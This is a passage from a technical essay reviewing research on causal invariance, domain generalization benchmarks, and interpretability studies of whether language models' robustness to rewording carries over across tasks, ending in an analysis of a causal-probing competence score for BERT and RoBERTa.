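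Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training should do well without any special method if the training environments cover nearly the whole range of possible environments. A language model's training text contains an enormous variety of wordings, and most everyday paraphrases probably resemble something in it. The model could then be robust to everyday rewording even if it relied on environmental properties, and only unusual wordings would reveal that reliance.

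These results don't refute the cross-task hypothesis, because it concerns models that are already highly competent. If training rarely finds invariant predictors, there may be few such models, and the hypothesis would be true but seldom useful. The nonlinear result is a more direct problem, because a model like the one in the proof would look almost perfectly competent on any test worded like its training text, but would fail on a distant rewording of the same task. Competence measured only on familiar wordings is therefore little basis for predicting performance on unfamiliar ones, on that task or any other.

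### Causal features against all features

Methods that aim for invariance have struggled to beat ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training algorithms on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, did as well in new environments as the best alternatives. The 2021 version of the paper reports that ordinary training averaged 81.9% accuracy on four image datasets, against 81.6% for the best published competitor on each. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes the test procedure for setting no clear rule on networks already trained on other images, which risks leaking information about the supposedly unseen environment.

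Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested features instead of algorithms. Each of their 16 tasks was to predict an outcome, such as income, diabetes or death in hospital, from a table of facts about people or institutions. For each task, they made a short list of features that almost certainly cause the outcome and a longer list of "arguably causal" features, which adds those that might cause it. For diabetes, education is on the short list. Obesity is only on the longer one, because diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure is on neither, because it is more likely a result of diabetes.

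In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature had the highest accuracy, within statistical error, both in the training environment and in new ones. In 7 tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy than the strictly causal models when the environment changed. The strictly causal models lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, where they were stable because they ignored their input and always gave the majority answer, like the program that always answers "animal".

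Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, a set of conference slides, give some idea of the size of the gaps. They used the same three groups of features. Each cell shows accuracy in the training environments, followed by accuracy in new ones:

| Training method | Causal | Causal and arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 81.2%, 69.9% | 84.8%, 76.7% | 85.2%, 77.0% |
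| Ordinary neural network | 80.5%, 69.7% | 81.9%, 73.8% | 83.6%, 73.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 67.9%, 61.2% | 68.2%, 63.0% | 71.2%, 64.9% |

Boosted trees are about 7 points more accurate in new environments when they use all features instead of only the strictly causal ones. The arguably causal features account for all but 0.3 points of that gain, which come from the remaining features. For the ordinary neural network, those remaining features lower accuracy in new environments by half a point.

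The guarantee for causal predictors assumes that they use *all* the direct causes. The strict lists were short (5 features out of 7,491 for hospital deaths) and probably left many causes out. The longer lists are a fairer test of the theory. In 15 of the 16 tasks, Nastl and Hardt could not distinguish the accuracy that models using these lists lost in new environments from the accuracy that the full models lost. Their results are therefore good evidence that non-causal features do little harm in data like this, and weaker evidence that causal features have no special value.

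Nastl and Hardt also checked whether they had misjudged some features. For each task, they trained models on 500 random subsets of the features, and almost none did significantly better in new environments than the model trained on all the features. The few exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. They all left out the skill the question tested, which is odd because that skill is almost certainly a cause of the result.

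### Why the extra features help

A trained model may not be invariant because a hidden factor influences both the features and the outcome. In an example from *When Shift Happens* (Reddy and colleagues, 2025), such a factor differs between environments. The outcome rises with a feature inside each environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that the outcome falls as the feature rises. Invariant risk minimization makes much the same mistake. Adding a feature that carries information about the hidden factor can correct it, even if that feature has no effect on the outcome.

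In "the team in grey ___ winning", a British writer might choose "are" where an American would choose "is". The spelling "grey" does not cause the choice, but it suggests that the writer is British. A model that used this clue would be more accurate on ordinary text, but it might also change its answer if an editor changed "grey" to "gray" and left the verb alone.

A feature can also be stable without being a cause. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) compares three predictors in an invented example. One uses an unstable feature, and is almost perfect in training but has a loss of 50% in a new environment. Another uses the direct causes of the label and has a loss of 20% everywhere. The best uses only an effect of the label, and its loss is small everywhere because the label produces that effect in the same way in every environment. In the five tasks where Nastl and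 Hardt could identify effects of the outcome, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a similar result for hospital patients, where a model did better with all the variables than with the causal ones alone. This may be because the other variables contain information that the measured causes miss.

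Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, add that the available environments often don't reveal which features are invariant, and that a truly invariant set may still predict poorly in the one environment someone cares about. They then consider a user who has a few labelled examples from that environment and a list of feature sets that might be invariant. For linear regression, they prove that the list reliably helps only if the best set beats the others by a margin of roughly

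$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidate sets})}{\text{number of labelled examples}}.$$

With 20 candidates and 100 examples, the difference in squared error is about 0.03, ignoring constants. Larger shifts produce larger margins, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new environment is very different from the old ones.

### Accuracy on the line

Defenders of invariance have another reply, which is that the benchmarks rarely contain the shifts that would reveal its advantage. On many benchmarks, the models that are most accurate in the training environment are also the most accurate in new ones. Miller and colleagues called this "accuracy on the line" in 2021. As Salaudeen and colleagues state the definition, there is a number $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that

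$$\big| N^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{train}}(f)) - a \cdot N^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)) \big| \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every model } f,$$

where $N^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. If $a$ is positive, models that do better in training environments do better in new ones. If it is negative, they do worse.

Accuracy on the line with a positive $a$ does not hold for every kind of rewording. If it did, evaluators would have little need for a measure of competence, because ordinary accuracy would already rank models by their accuracy on reworded questions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relationship. The archive of complaints and queries had both, because the clerks mislabelled a fifth of the messages and the software added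 a code.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark with strong accuracy on the line is the wrong place to test for spurious correlations. In an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) say that in a useful benchmark, the non-causal correlations reverse in the new environment or become much weaker relative to the noise. When that happens, strong accuracy on the line disappears. Most of the leading datasets in the 2025 paper's audit still showed it.

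Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a program that learned to recognize collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after making the diagnosis. If a new hospital's X-rays also come mostly from treated patients, a program that relies on the tube will seem to generalize well. Its weakness will appear only with untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

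Adding more environments does not help if they all favour the same shortcut. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports the effect of adding an environment to the coloured-digits test. The worst result remained far below the typical one when the added environment had the usual correlation, but the gap was much smaller when the correlation was reversed.

This argument explains how causal features could be useful and still show no advantage in the tabular datasets that Nastl and Hardt studied. It doesn't show how often harmful reversals occur. Excluding every benchmark on which accuracy predicts generalization also excludes the evidence that such reversals may be uncommon. Nastl and Hardt accept that their findings do not contradict the theory, and causal features did better in their artificial data once the shift was strong enough. They think it is up to supporters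 of causal methods to produce real datasets where those methods do better.

Rewording has an advantage here over hospital records, because an evaluator can create the reversal instead of waiting for a dataset in which it happens naturally. The rewritten test of animals and tools was one such reversal.

### Reversals inside an average

Benchmarks that show accuracy on the line may still contain subsets on which models with higher accuracy in the training environments do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues trained hundreds or thousands of models on each dataset and searched the test examples from new environments for such subsets. For chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy in the training environments and accuracy in the new one was 0.86 over the full test set, but −0.60 on a subset with 77% of the images.

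They also tested one text dataset, online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not. Using 710 models, from BERT to GPT-2, they found a subset of 25,000 comments, about half the test set, with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. For a dataset of drawings and photographs, the largest such subset had only 250 images, or 6%.

A search for reversals will tend to find some, so the controls matter. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlations with another. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. When the two groups of models had entirely different designs, the reversals on the X-rays changed in strength but persisted. The method doesn't identify the feature responsible, and for most of the datasets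 nobody has a convincing description of what the selected examples share.

In rewording studies, an average over many paraphrases can therefore hide a large group of questions on which the apparently better model is more fragile. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) raise a related doubt about question answering in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, which compares results on unfamiliar datasets against known shortcuts.

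The reversals did not appear in models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions and had no further training on these datasets. Correlations between their accuracies on the original and selected images ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of robustness. The models may have seen all of these images in training or none of them, and in either case the selected images would be no less familiar than the rest. The same problem arises in tests of large language models whenever the evaluator does not know which wordings were in the training text.

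## What must hold for robustness to carry over to another task

The definition of invariance covers one task at a time, so even full competence at choosing verbs guarantees stable answers only on that task. To predict how the same model will choose between "this" and "these", an evaluator must also make assumptions about the second task.

Call the tasks A and B, and let $r(x)$ be the model's internal representation of the causal properties they share when it reads a text $x$. A model that is competent at A answers it with $f_A(x) = h_A(r(x))$, and $r(x)$ stays the same when someone rewords one of A's questions. Suppose the model answers B with $f_B(x) = h_B(r(x), q(x))$, where $q(x)$ represents any causal properties that B has and A lacks. If $x'$ is a rewrite of one of B's questions that leaves $r$ and $q$ unchanged, then

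$$f_B(x') = h_B(r(x'), q(x')) = h_B(r(x), q(x)) = f_B(x),$$

and the answer survives the rewrite. Competence at A tells an evaluator how $r$ behaves on A's questions. It leaves open how $r$ behaves on B's questions, whether $q$ is stable, and whether the model answers B in this way at all. The hypothesis therefore needs five premises:

1. A and B share causal properties.
2. The model represents those properties in the same way for both tasks.
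3. The model reads its answer to B from that representation and not from a surface cue.
4. B has no other causal property that the model handles badly.
5. The rewrites change only properties that are environmental for B.

Davies and colleagues state only that the tasks share causal properties. The five premises together are enough for robustness on B, but a model can be robust without them. It might keep a separate representation of grammatical number for each task, and both might work well. Its competence at A would then give no reason to expect robustness on B, and any correlation between the two would need another explanation, such as better-trained models being better at everything. The hypothesis is about a correlation, so the premises don't have to hold for every model and task, only often enough for the correlation to show up in the data.

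### Tasks that match less well than they seem

Two tasks can appear to share a causal property because people use the same word for different properties. In "the scissors ___ on the table", the verb is "are", although there is only one tool. The verb depends on grammatical number, while the answer to "how many tools are on the table?" depends on the number of tools. An evaluator who labeled both tasks "number" would expect, without reason, that robustness on one would carry over to the other.

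The experiments of Davies and colleagues show how much the hypothesis's predictions depend on the list of properties. They use 14 tasks, each about a different relation between words, such as what category a thing belongs to, what it is part of or what people use it for. In their set-up, each task has exactly one causal property, which no other task shares. On that description, the hypothesis makes no prediction about any pair of tasks. They admit that the tasks are not really independent, since knowing that a tree has leaves helps you tell whether it is a plant. Testing the hypothesis on these tasks would require a finer list of properties, drawn up before anyone saw the results.

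A rewrite that preserves the correct answer on one task can change it on another. For example, choosing a verb form and choosing among "this", "these", "that" and "those" both depend on grammatical number, but the second choice also depends on distance. Changing "the orangutans over here" to "the orangutans over there" doesn't affect the verb, but it changes "these" to "those". An evaluator who reused rewrites from the verb task would count a model's correct change of answer as a failure of robustness.

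In another appendix, Davies and colleagues warn that tasks may have opposite causal and environmental properties, as choosing verbs and naming categories do, so they expect that training a model to be invariant for one task will make it worse at others. Tasks can conflict even when they share a causal property. A model trained to ignore everything except grammatical number might become very competent at verbs but lose track of distance, which it needs to choose between "these" and "those". Competence is thus a poor sign for other tasks if it comes from discarding information, and a better one if the model selects the right information and keeps the rest available.

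A model can also handle the property that both tasks share but fail on one that only B has. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) tested four models, including BERT, on whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "there is an orangutan in the tree" implies "there is an ape in the tree". Adding "not" reverses the implication, so "there is not an ape in the tree" implies "there is not an orangutan in the tree". The models did well without "not", which shows that they had learned how the words were related. When "not" applied to the word that changed, their accuracy was well below chance, and BERT's was almost zero.

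A model that ignores "not" entirely is consistent, because it answers incorrectly in every wording. A model that handles "not" but fails on "never" would answer correctly until someone replaced "not" with "never". In both cases, a high score on a task about categories would have poorly predicted how the model handles negation.

### Answers that follow the right property some of the time

Even when the tasks match and the rewrites are safe, the model may answer task B from a surface cue. Suppose task A is choosing verb forms, and task B is answering "yes" or "no" to whether a phrase is correct English. Half the phrases are like "these hammers" and half are like "these hammer". Grammatical number decides the answer, as it does for verbs, but the model could instead answer "yes" whenever the word after "these" ends in "s".

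With an adjective inserted, "these heavy hammers" is still correct and "these heavy hammer" is still wrong, but the word after "these" is now "heavy", which doesn't end in "s". The shortcut's answer therefore changes from "yes" to "no" on the plural half of the phrases and stays "no" on the singular half.

Let $w$ be the share of items on which the model follows the number of the noun. It follows the shortcut on the rest, half of which are plural. Then

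$$\text{consistency} = w + \frac{1-w}{2} = 1 - \frac{1-w}{2}.$$

| $w$ | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with adjective | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy in the original wording is 100% in every row, so $w$ can't be inferred from it. Competence at A doesn't determine $w$ either. A model with $w = 1$ and a model with $w = 0.4$ could both be fully competent at choosing verbs, yet the first would be 100% consistent on B and the second 70%. For the hypothesis to hold across models, those more competent at A must tend to have a higher $w$ on B, which the theory of invariance does not guarantee.

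Testing a single rewrite also makes a model look better than it is, because half the answers that follow the cue survive by luck. Suppose that each of $k$ rewrites flips a cue on a random half of the items, independently of the others. The share of items with the same answer in the original and all the rewrites is then

$$w + \frac{1-w}{2^k}.$$

At $w = 0.4$ the score is 70% with one rewrite, 47.5% with three and about 40% with ten. With enough rewrites it approaches $w$. But someone who can run ten rewrites of B can measure robustness on B directly and doesn't need to predict it from A.

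### One task in several formats

Researchers can look inside a model to see whether it represents a property the same way in different settings. Much of this work concerns *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. A large model has hundreds or thousands of them.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared formats of the same task. They used seven relations between words, including opposites, plurals and categories ("apple" and "fruit"). Each relation appeared in three formats: examples in English, examples in another language, and English multiple choice. They gave four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

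To find which heads produce the answers, they took prompts whose examples illustrate a relation (hot and cold, big and small) and spoiled them by changing the first word of each pair (house and cold, eagle and small). Then they copied one head's average output from the intact prompts into a spoiled prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The summed output of the heads with the largest effects is called a *function vector*. Separately, they looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts illustrated the same relation, whatever the format. The summed output of those heads is called a *concept vector*.

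Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while concept vectors were much more stable. In all four models, the top five heads for the two kinds of vector did not overlap.

In one example of this difference, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". The model gave a 49% probability to the start of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". They then added a vector for "opposite" to the model's activations, the numbers it computes from the prompt. The table shows which output gained the most probability.

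| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French examples | Start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model more likely to output a bracket, because answers in that format start with one. So the vector encoded the format as well as the relation.

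These models therefore have a stable representation of "opposite", but their answers come mainly from heads that represent it differently in each format. To check this, Opiełka and colleagues copied outputs from one format into another. The heads with the largest effects again included function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads. Some information did carry over, since copying from multiple choice to English examples raised the probability of the right answer by up to 23 points, but copying in the opposite direction raised it by at most 2. Their search required a head to represent all seven relations, so it may have missed heads that represent one relation stably and do affect the answer.

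Other studies of format disagree about how much of a model's task representation is shared across prompt formats. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that describe it, and found different, partly overlapping mechanisms. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) made the same comparison and found that both kinds of prompt activate some of the same attention heads, whose outputs describe the task in words. How strongly a prompt activated these heads helped explain how well the model did, and some failures occurred because representations of other tasks competed with the right one. On this account, a model can use the same representation across prompts and still be sensitive to wording, because some wordings activate it only weakly.

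*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. It finds that language models internally spread apart prompts with the same meaning, whereas smaller neural networks cluster similar inputs.

The differences can be large even when the format stays the same. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked for *circuits*, small parts of a model that reproduce its behaviour on a task when the researchers disable the rest. They made variants of four simple tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other's variant. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

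One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a given box contains. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions. The same circuit recovered 27% on questions about the eighth object. Moving an object down the list doesn't change what is in its box, so a rewrite that reorders the list could make the model use different parts of itself to answer the same question.

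### One property in several tasks

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested whether a representation found on one task works on another. They gave Qwen2.5-7B false claims stated with more or less authority, such as "The grass is definitely purple" or the same claim described as an unverified rumor, then asked the model to name the colour of grass. A parallel task used false claims about what objects are made of. Authority strongly affected the model's answers on both tasks. On the materials task, the model repeated the false claim 58% of the time when the prompt stated it with high authority and 2% of the time otherwise.

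For each task, they calculated the average difference between the model's activations on high-authority and low-authority prompts. This difference is a *direction*, a weighted combination of activations that tracks authority. They then swapped the values along that direction between matched prompts at eight layers, and measured how much this reduced the gap in how often the model repeated the false claim. A 100% reduction would mean that the model repeated the claim equally often for both kinds of prompt.

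| Task the model answers | Direction from the same task | Direction from the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 73.6% | 21.4% |
| Materials | 57.4% | 8.5% |

Each direction was three to seven times as effective on its own task as on the other. On the materials task, the best of eight control directions closed 4.3% of the gap, and the direction from colours did only slightly better. On the colours task, the direction from materials clearly beat its controls, so some of its influence carried over.

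The values along the direction transferred much better than the direction itself. Shih and colleagues took values from colour prompts, inserted them along the direction for materials, and closed 68.4% of the gap. When they broke the link between the values and authority, the figure fell to 7.7%. The model seems to use a similar signal for authority in both tasks but to store it in different places, so an evaluator who found the signal in one task would still need to find it in the other. The researchers caution that the tasks might share a nonlinear representation that their method cannot detect, and that differences in the prompts might also explain the direction's weak transfer.

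Authority is not a causal property in either task, meaning that it does not determine the correct answer. Grass is green even if someone confidently says it is purple. A property that does determine the answer might carry over better. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) studies such a property, mainly in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. In the main task, a character sees where an object is and looks away while it moves, and the model has to name the place where the character believes it is. A second task replaces the belief with a photograph taken before the move. A third uses Python, where `b = a.copy()` keeps the old contents of a list when `a` changes, while `b = a` does not. In all three, the answer depends on whether a record of the world is out of date.

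They measured how much each of the model's 1,920 attention heads contributed to detecting this, and compared the results between tasks. The correlations were 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. Then they changed the outputs of 22 of the heads that mattered for beliefs, using directions from each task. The table shows the effect on the model's preference between the answers, as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction.

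| Task the model answers | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

When they shuffled the same directions among the heads, almost all of the effect disappeared. This is the best evidence here that a model can use one representation of a causal property for tasks that look very different. However, directions from code transferred well to beliefs but poorly to photographs, although the photograph stories are much more like the belief stories than like code.

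The percentages are not directly comparable with those of Shih and colleagues, who swapped values that occur naturally in the model. Sahin and colleagues instead shifted the heads' outputs by a fixed amount. This shows that a direction can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on that direction. Neither team measured whether models with more similar representations are also more robust to rewording.

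A circuit that works on two tasks may combine separate mechanisms rather than show a shared one. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the questions about boxes and used a standard method to find a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on boxes, but it had combined parts of the circuits for each task. The circuit found on addition alone scored below 0% on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone recovered only 12% on addition. Only 28% of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in both single-task circuits. Finding a mechanism on one task and then testing it on the other, as both studies above did, is therefore a better way to check whether the tasks share it.

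### Properties that a model represents but does not use

A model may represent grammatical number in the same way in both tasks and still not use that representation to answer B. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this problem in small models that process nested brackets, a task where the right method is known exactly. The researchers could read three properties from the models' activations: how deeply the brackets were nested, how far apart they were in the structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Erasing the representations of depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but performance collapsed when the researchers blocked the models' access to the bracket that had to close next.

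The same gap appears for categories, the subject of one of the 14 tasks that Davies and colleagues used. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the category above a word in a hierarchy can be read from a model's activations, and whether changing those activations changes the word the model predicts. The category could be read in all four models, with accuracies from about 0.5 to 0.9. But in one of them, Qwen3 14B, changing the activations often had little effect on the prediction.

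Shih and colleagues found an extreme case with questions about countries and American states. A direction learned on one set of questions distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly on the other. But swapping values along that direction changed how often the model repeated the false claim by at most 4 percentage points, while changing the authority itself changed it by more than 45 points. They swapped values in one layer at a time, and swapping several layers together might have had a larger effect.

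Wording can affect whether a model uses what it has worked out. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on counting repeated items, with 10 as the correct answer. The model answered 14 with the original instruction and 10 with a "how many" version, although the researchers could read the number 10 from its activations just before a late layer in both cases. With a "tally" version, the model answered 10 even though the number at that point was 8. An evaluator who checked only for the correct number at that point would have mispredicted the outcome for two of these three wordings.

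In the yes/no example, $w$ could have any value even if the causal property can be read from the model's activations. Studies that only read properties from activations therefore support at most the premise about shared representations. To learn whether the model uses these representations for B, researchers have to change them while the model is answering B.

### When tasks share a weakness

Related tasks can also share a mechanism that makes the model fragile. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied a model's tendency to copy from irrelevant sentences. If "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" comes before a question about the capital of China, the model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". Adding the sentence doesn't change the correct answer, so it is a meaning-preserving rewrite.

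They tested 19 relations in four families, such as categories and parts of wholes. For each relation, they found 80 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal reduced the copying, then tested each set of heads on all the relations. They scored each set against the average set on the same relation, on a scale where 1 is the full harm done by the irrelevant sentence. Sets scored 0.51 above average on their own relation, 0.07 above on other relations in the same family and 0.05 below on relations in other families.

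Belonging to the same family therefore helped only slightly, which weakens the case for grouping related tasks into clusters and forecasting robustness within them. But the relations also shared a large core of heads. When Zheng and Shi searched all the relations together, 75 of the 80 heads they found had also appeared in at least one search on a single relation. Removing these 80 heads reduced copying about as much, on average, as removing the heads specific to each relation, and the model still answered questions without an irrelevant sentence almost as well as before.

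A model's robustness on tasks about capitals and tasks about body parts could rise and fall together because both depend on how strongly the model copies from irrelevant text, even though the tasks share no causal property. A study that finds that competence on task A correlates with robustness on task B would need to rule out such common weaknesses before attributing the correlation to shared causal properties. One way is to include pairs of tasks with no causal property in common. If the correlation is equally strong for those pairs, shared causal properties do not explain it.

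### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

An evaluator who knows which internal representation a model uses for a task can predict well whether the model's answers on that task are right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used five tasks for which other researchers had already worked out at least part of the mechanism. In one, the model must say whether a price lies between two limits. They located the representation of an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. Then they copied that representation from a new question into several questions the model was known to answer correctly. If the model's outputs matched what the copied result implied, they predicted that its answer to the new question was right.

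In effect, the method estimates whether an item belongs to the share $w$ of items on which the model follows the causal property. The researchers tested it on ten kinds of altered question, including rephrasing, typing errors, different currencies and other languages. They scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method scored highest in eight of the ten tests and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. In a task about who receives an object, for example, changing the language of the names cut the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. On that test, the method scored 0.997 and the model's own confidence scored 0.767.

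The method's advantage was less clear in one of the tests that rephrased the questions. It scored 0.772 and the model's confidence scored 0.739, a difference within the margin of error. The method also did no better than confidence on ordinary questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. Huang and colleagues think this is because those questions have little in common beyond being multiple choice, so the researchers knew only a small part of how the model answers them.

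Some representations in earlier layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right. The researchers suggest that the model computes these easily whether or not its answer is right, and goes wrong later. A model could therefore represent a shared property correctly, use it in both tasks, and still make mistakes in a later step that only one task requires.

These results support the idea behind the hypothesis, that a model's use of causal properties is informative about its behaviour in unfamiliar wordings. But every prediction concerned the task on which researchers had located the mechanism. To apply such a prediction to another task, they would need evidence that the model uses the same mechanism there. The results for colours and materials show that transfer can fail even when two tasks have the same prompt structure.

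## Measuring competence by intervening inside the model

Testing the cross-task hypothesis requires a score for a model's competence on the first task. Davies and colleagues propose measuring this competence with *causal probing*, which involves keeping the text fixed, changing the model's internal representation of one property, and checking whether its answer changes.

### Changing one property in the model's state

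In "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", BERT represents the blank as a list of 768 numbers, which it updates at each layer. The list in the final layer, called the state $h$, determines how likely each word is to fill the blank. The method has three steps.

1. **Train a probe.** A probe is a small network that reads a property from a model's state. Here it receives the state at the blank together with the state at a candidate word, and learns to output 1 if the word is the right answer ("device") and 0 if it is the answer to some other question from the same task ("fruit", say). Each relation between words has its own probe.
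2. **Alter the state.** The gradient of the probe's error shows how to adjust each number so that the probe reads a different value, $z'$. A method first developed for fooling image classifiers takes one step in that direction:

$$h' = h - \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_h L(g(h), z')\big).$$

3. **Compare the answers.** The last part of the model turns the altered state $h'$ into words, and the researchers compare its most likely words with the original ones.

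In the formula, $g$ is the probe and $L$ measures how far its output is from $z'$. (Davies and colleagues print a plus sign, but they describe a step that reduces the error, which requires a minus.) The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so nearly every number moves up or down by the same amount, $\varepsilon$. Davies and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. At 0.3 even random changes did considerable damage, and at smaller values hardly any answers changed.

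They intervene in the final layer because earlier researchers found that when they erased properties from earlier layers, BERT could often rebuild them in later ones. No layers follow the final one, so this can't happen there. But by then most of the model's computation is finished, and the state may mostly represent which word to output. A step that changes the answer there might be changing it directly rather than changing a property that led to it.

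### From changed answers to a score

The general definition of the score compares the model with a *competence graph*, a diagram of which properties determine the correct answer to a task:

$$\mathcal{C}_T(M \mid G_T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\; S\big(M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z)),\; G_T(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z))\big).$$

Here $M$ is the model, $G_T$ is the graph for task $T$, and $\mathrm{do}(z)$ means setting the properties to the values $z$. The function $S$ rates the similarity of two answers from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 if its answers change exactly as the graph predicts for every intervention on the properties.

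To compute this, Davies and colleagues need to know what the graph predicts, and they take a shortcut. If the intervention targets an environmental property, the graph predicts the model's own original answer. If it targets the causal property, the graph predicts any words except the original ones. With $n$ questions and $m$ properties, the score is

$$\hat{\mathcal{C}}_T = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \operatorname{overlap}\big(M(x_i \mid \mathrm{do}(Z_j = 0)),\; G_T(x_i \mid \mathrm{do}(Z_j = 0))\big),$$

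where the overlap is the share of the model's top $k$ words that appear in the graph's prediction. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the model's top words for the laser are "device", "tool" and "machine". After an intervention they are "device", "light" and "beam". If the intervention targeted the relation between a thing and its category, the overlap is 2/3, because two of the three words are new. If it targeted any other relation, the overlap is 1/3, because only "device" survived. The published scores average over every $k$ from 1 to 10.

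Because of this shortcut, the score does not depend on whether the answers are right. It also gives full credit for any change in the answer when the causal property changes, so a model that switched from "device" to "fruit" would score as well as one that switched to a sensible alternative.

### The results for BERT and RoBERTa

Davies and colleagues applied the score to BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model from 2019 with about 125 million parameters, using their 14 word-relation tasks. On each task, the models could choose only among words that correctly answer at least one of that task's questions.

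| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.3099 | 0.3094 |
| Average competence | 0.381 | 0.334 |
| Tasks with the higher accuracy | 8 | 6 |
| Tasks with the higher competence | 12 | 2 |

(Accuracy here is also an average over the top 1 to 10 words, so 0.31 isn't the share of questions where the first guess was right.)

The two models were almost equally accurate on average, and BERT was somewhat more competent. On the two tasks where RoBERTa was more competent, it was also much more accurate. To see whether differences in competence tracked differences in accuracy across tasks, Davies and colleagues calculated both differences between the models for each task and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.508 ($p = 0.064$).

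This correlation is weak evidence that the score measures something useful. If the two differences were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 6% of the time. With 14 tasks, its rough 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.8, and it comes from a single pair of models with nearly the same design. Accuracy and the score could also rise together whether or not the model used the causal property. On a task where a model gives certain words high probability, those words may be right more often and also harder to change by disturbing the model's internal state.

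### Reading the scores

Davies and colleagues compare the two models' scores with the score of an imaginary model whose answers change completely under every intervention. On each question, the imaginary model gets 1 for the causal relation and 0 for each of the other 13, so it scores $1/14$, about 0.07. Both models scored far above this on every task. Davies and colleagues conclude that both are much more competent than a model that does not distinguish causal from environmental properties.

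That conclusion doesn't follow, because there are many ways of not distinguishing them. Let $c$ be the share of top words that change when the intervention targets the causal relation, and let $e$ be the average share that change when it targets one of the others. The formula for the computed score then reduces to

$$\hat{\mathcal{C}}_T = \frac{c + 13(1 - e)}{14}.$$

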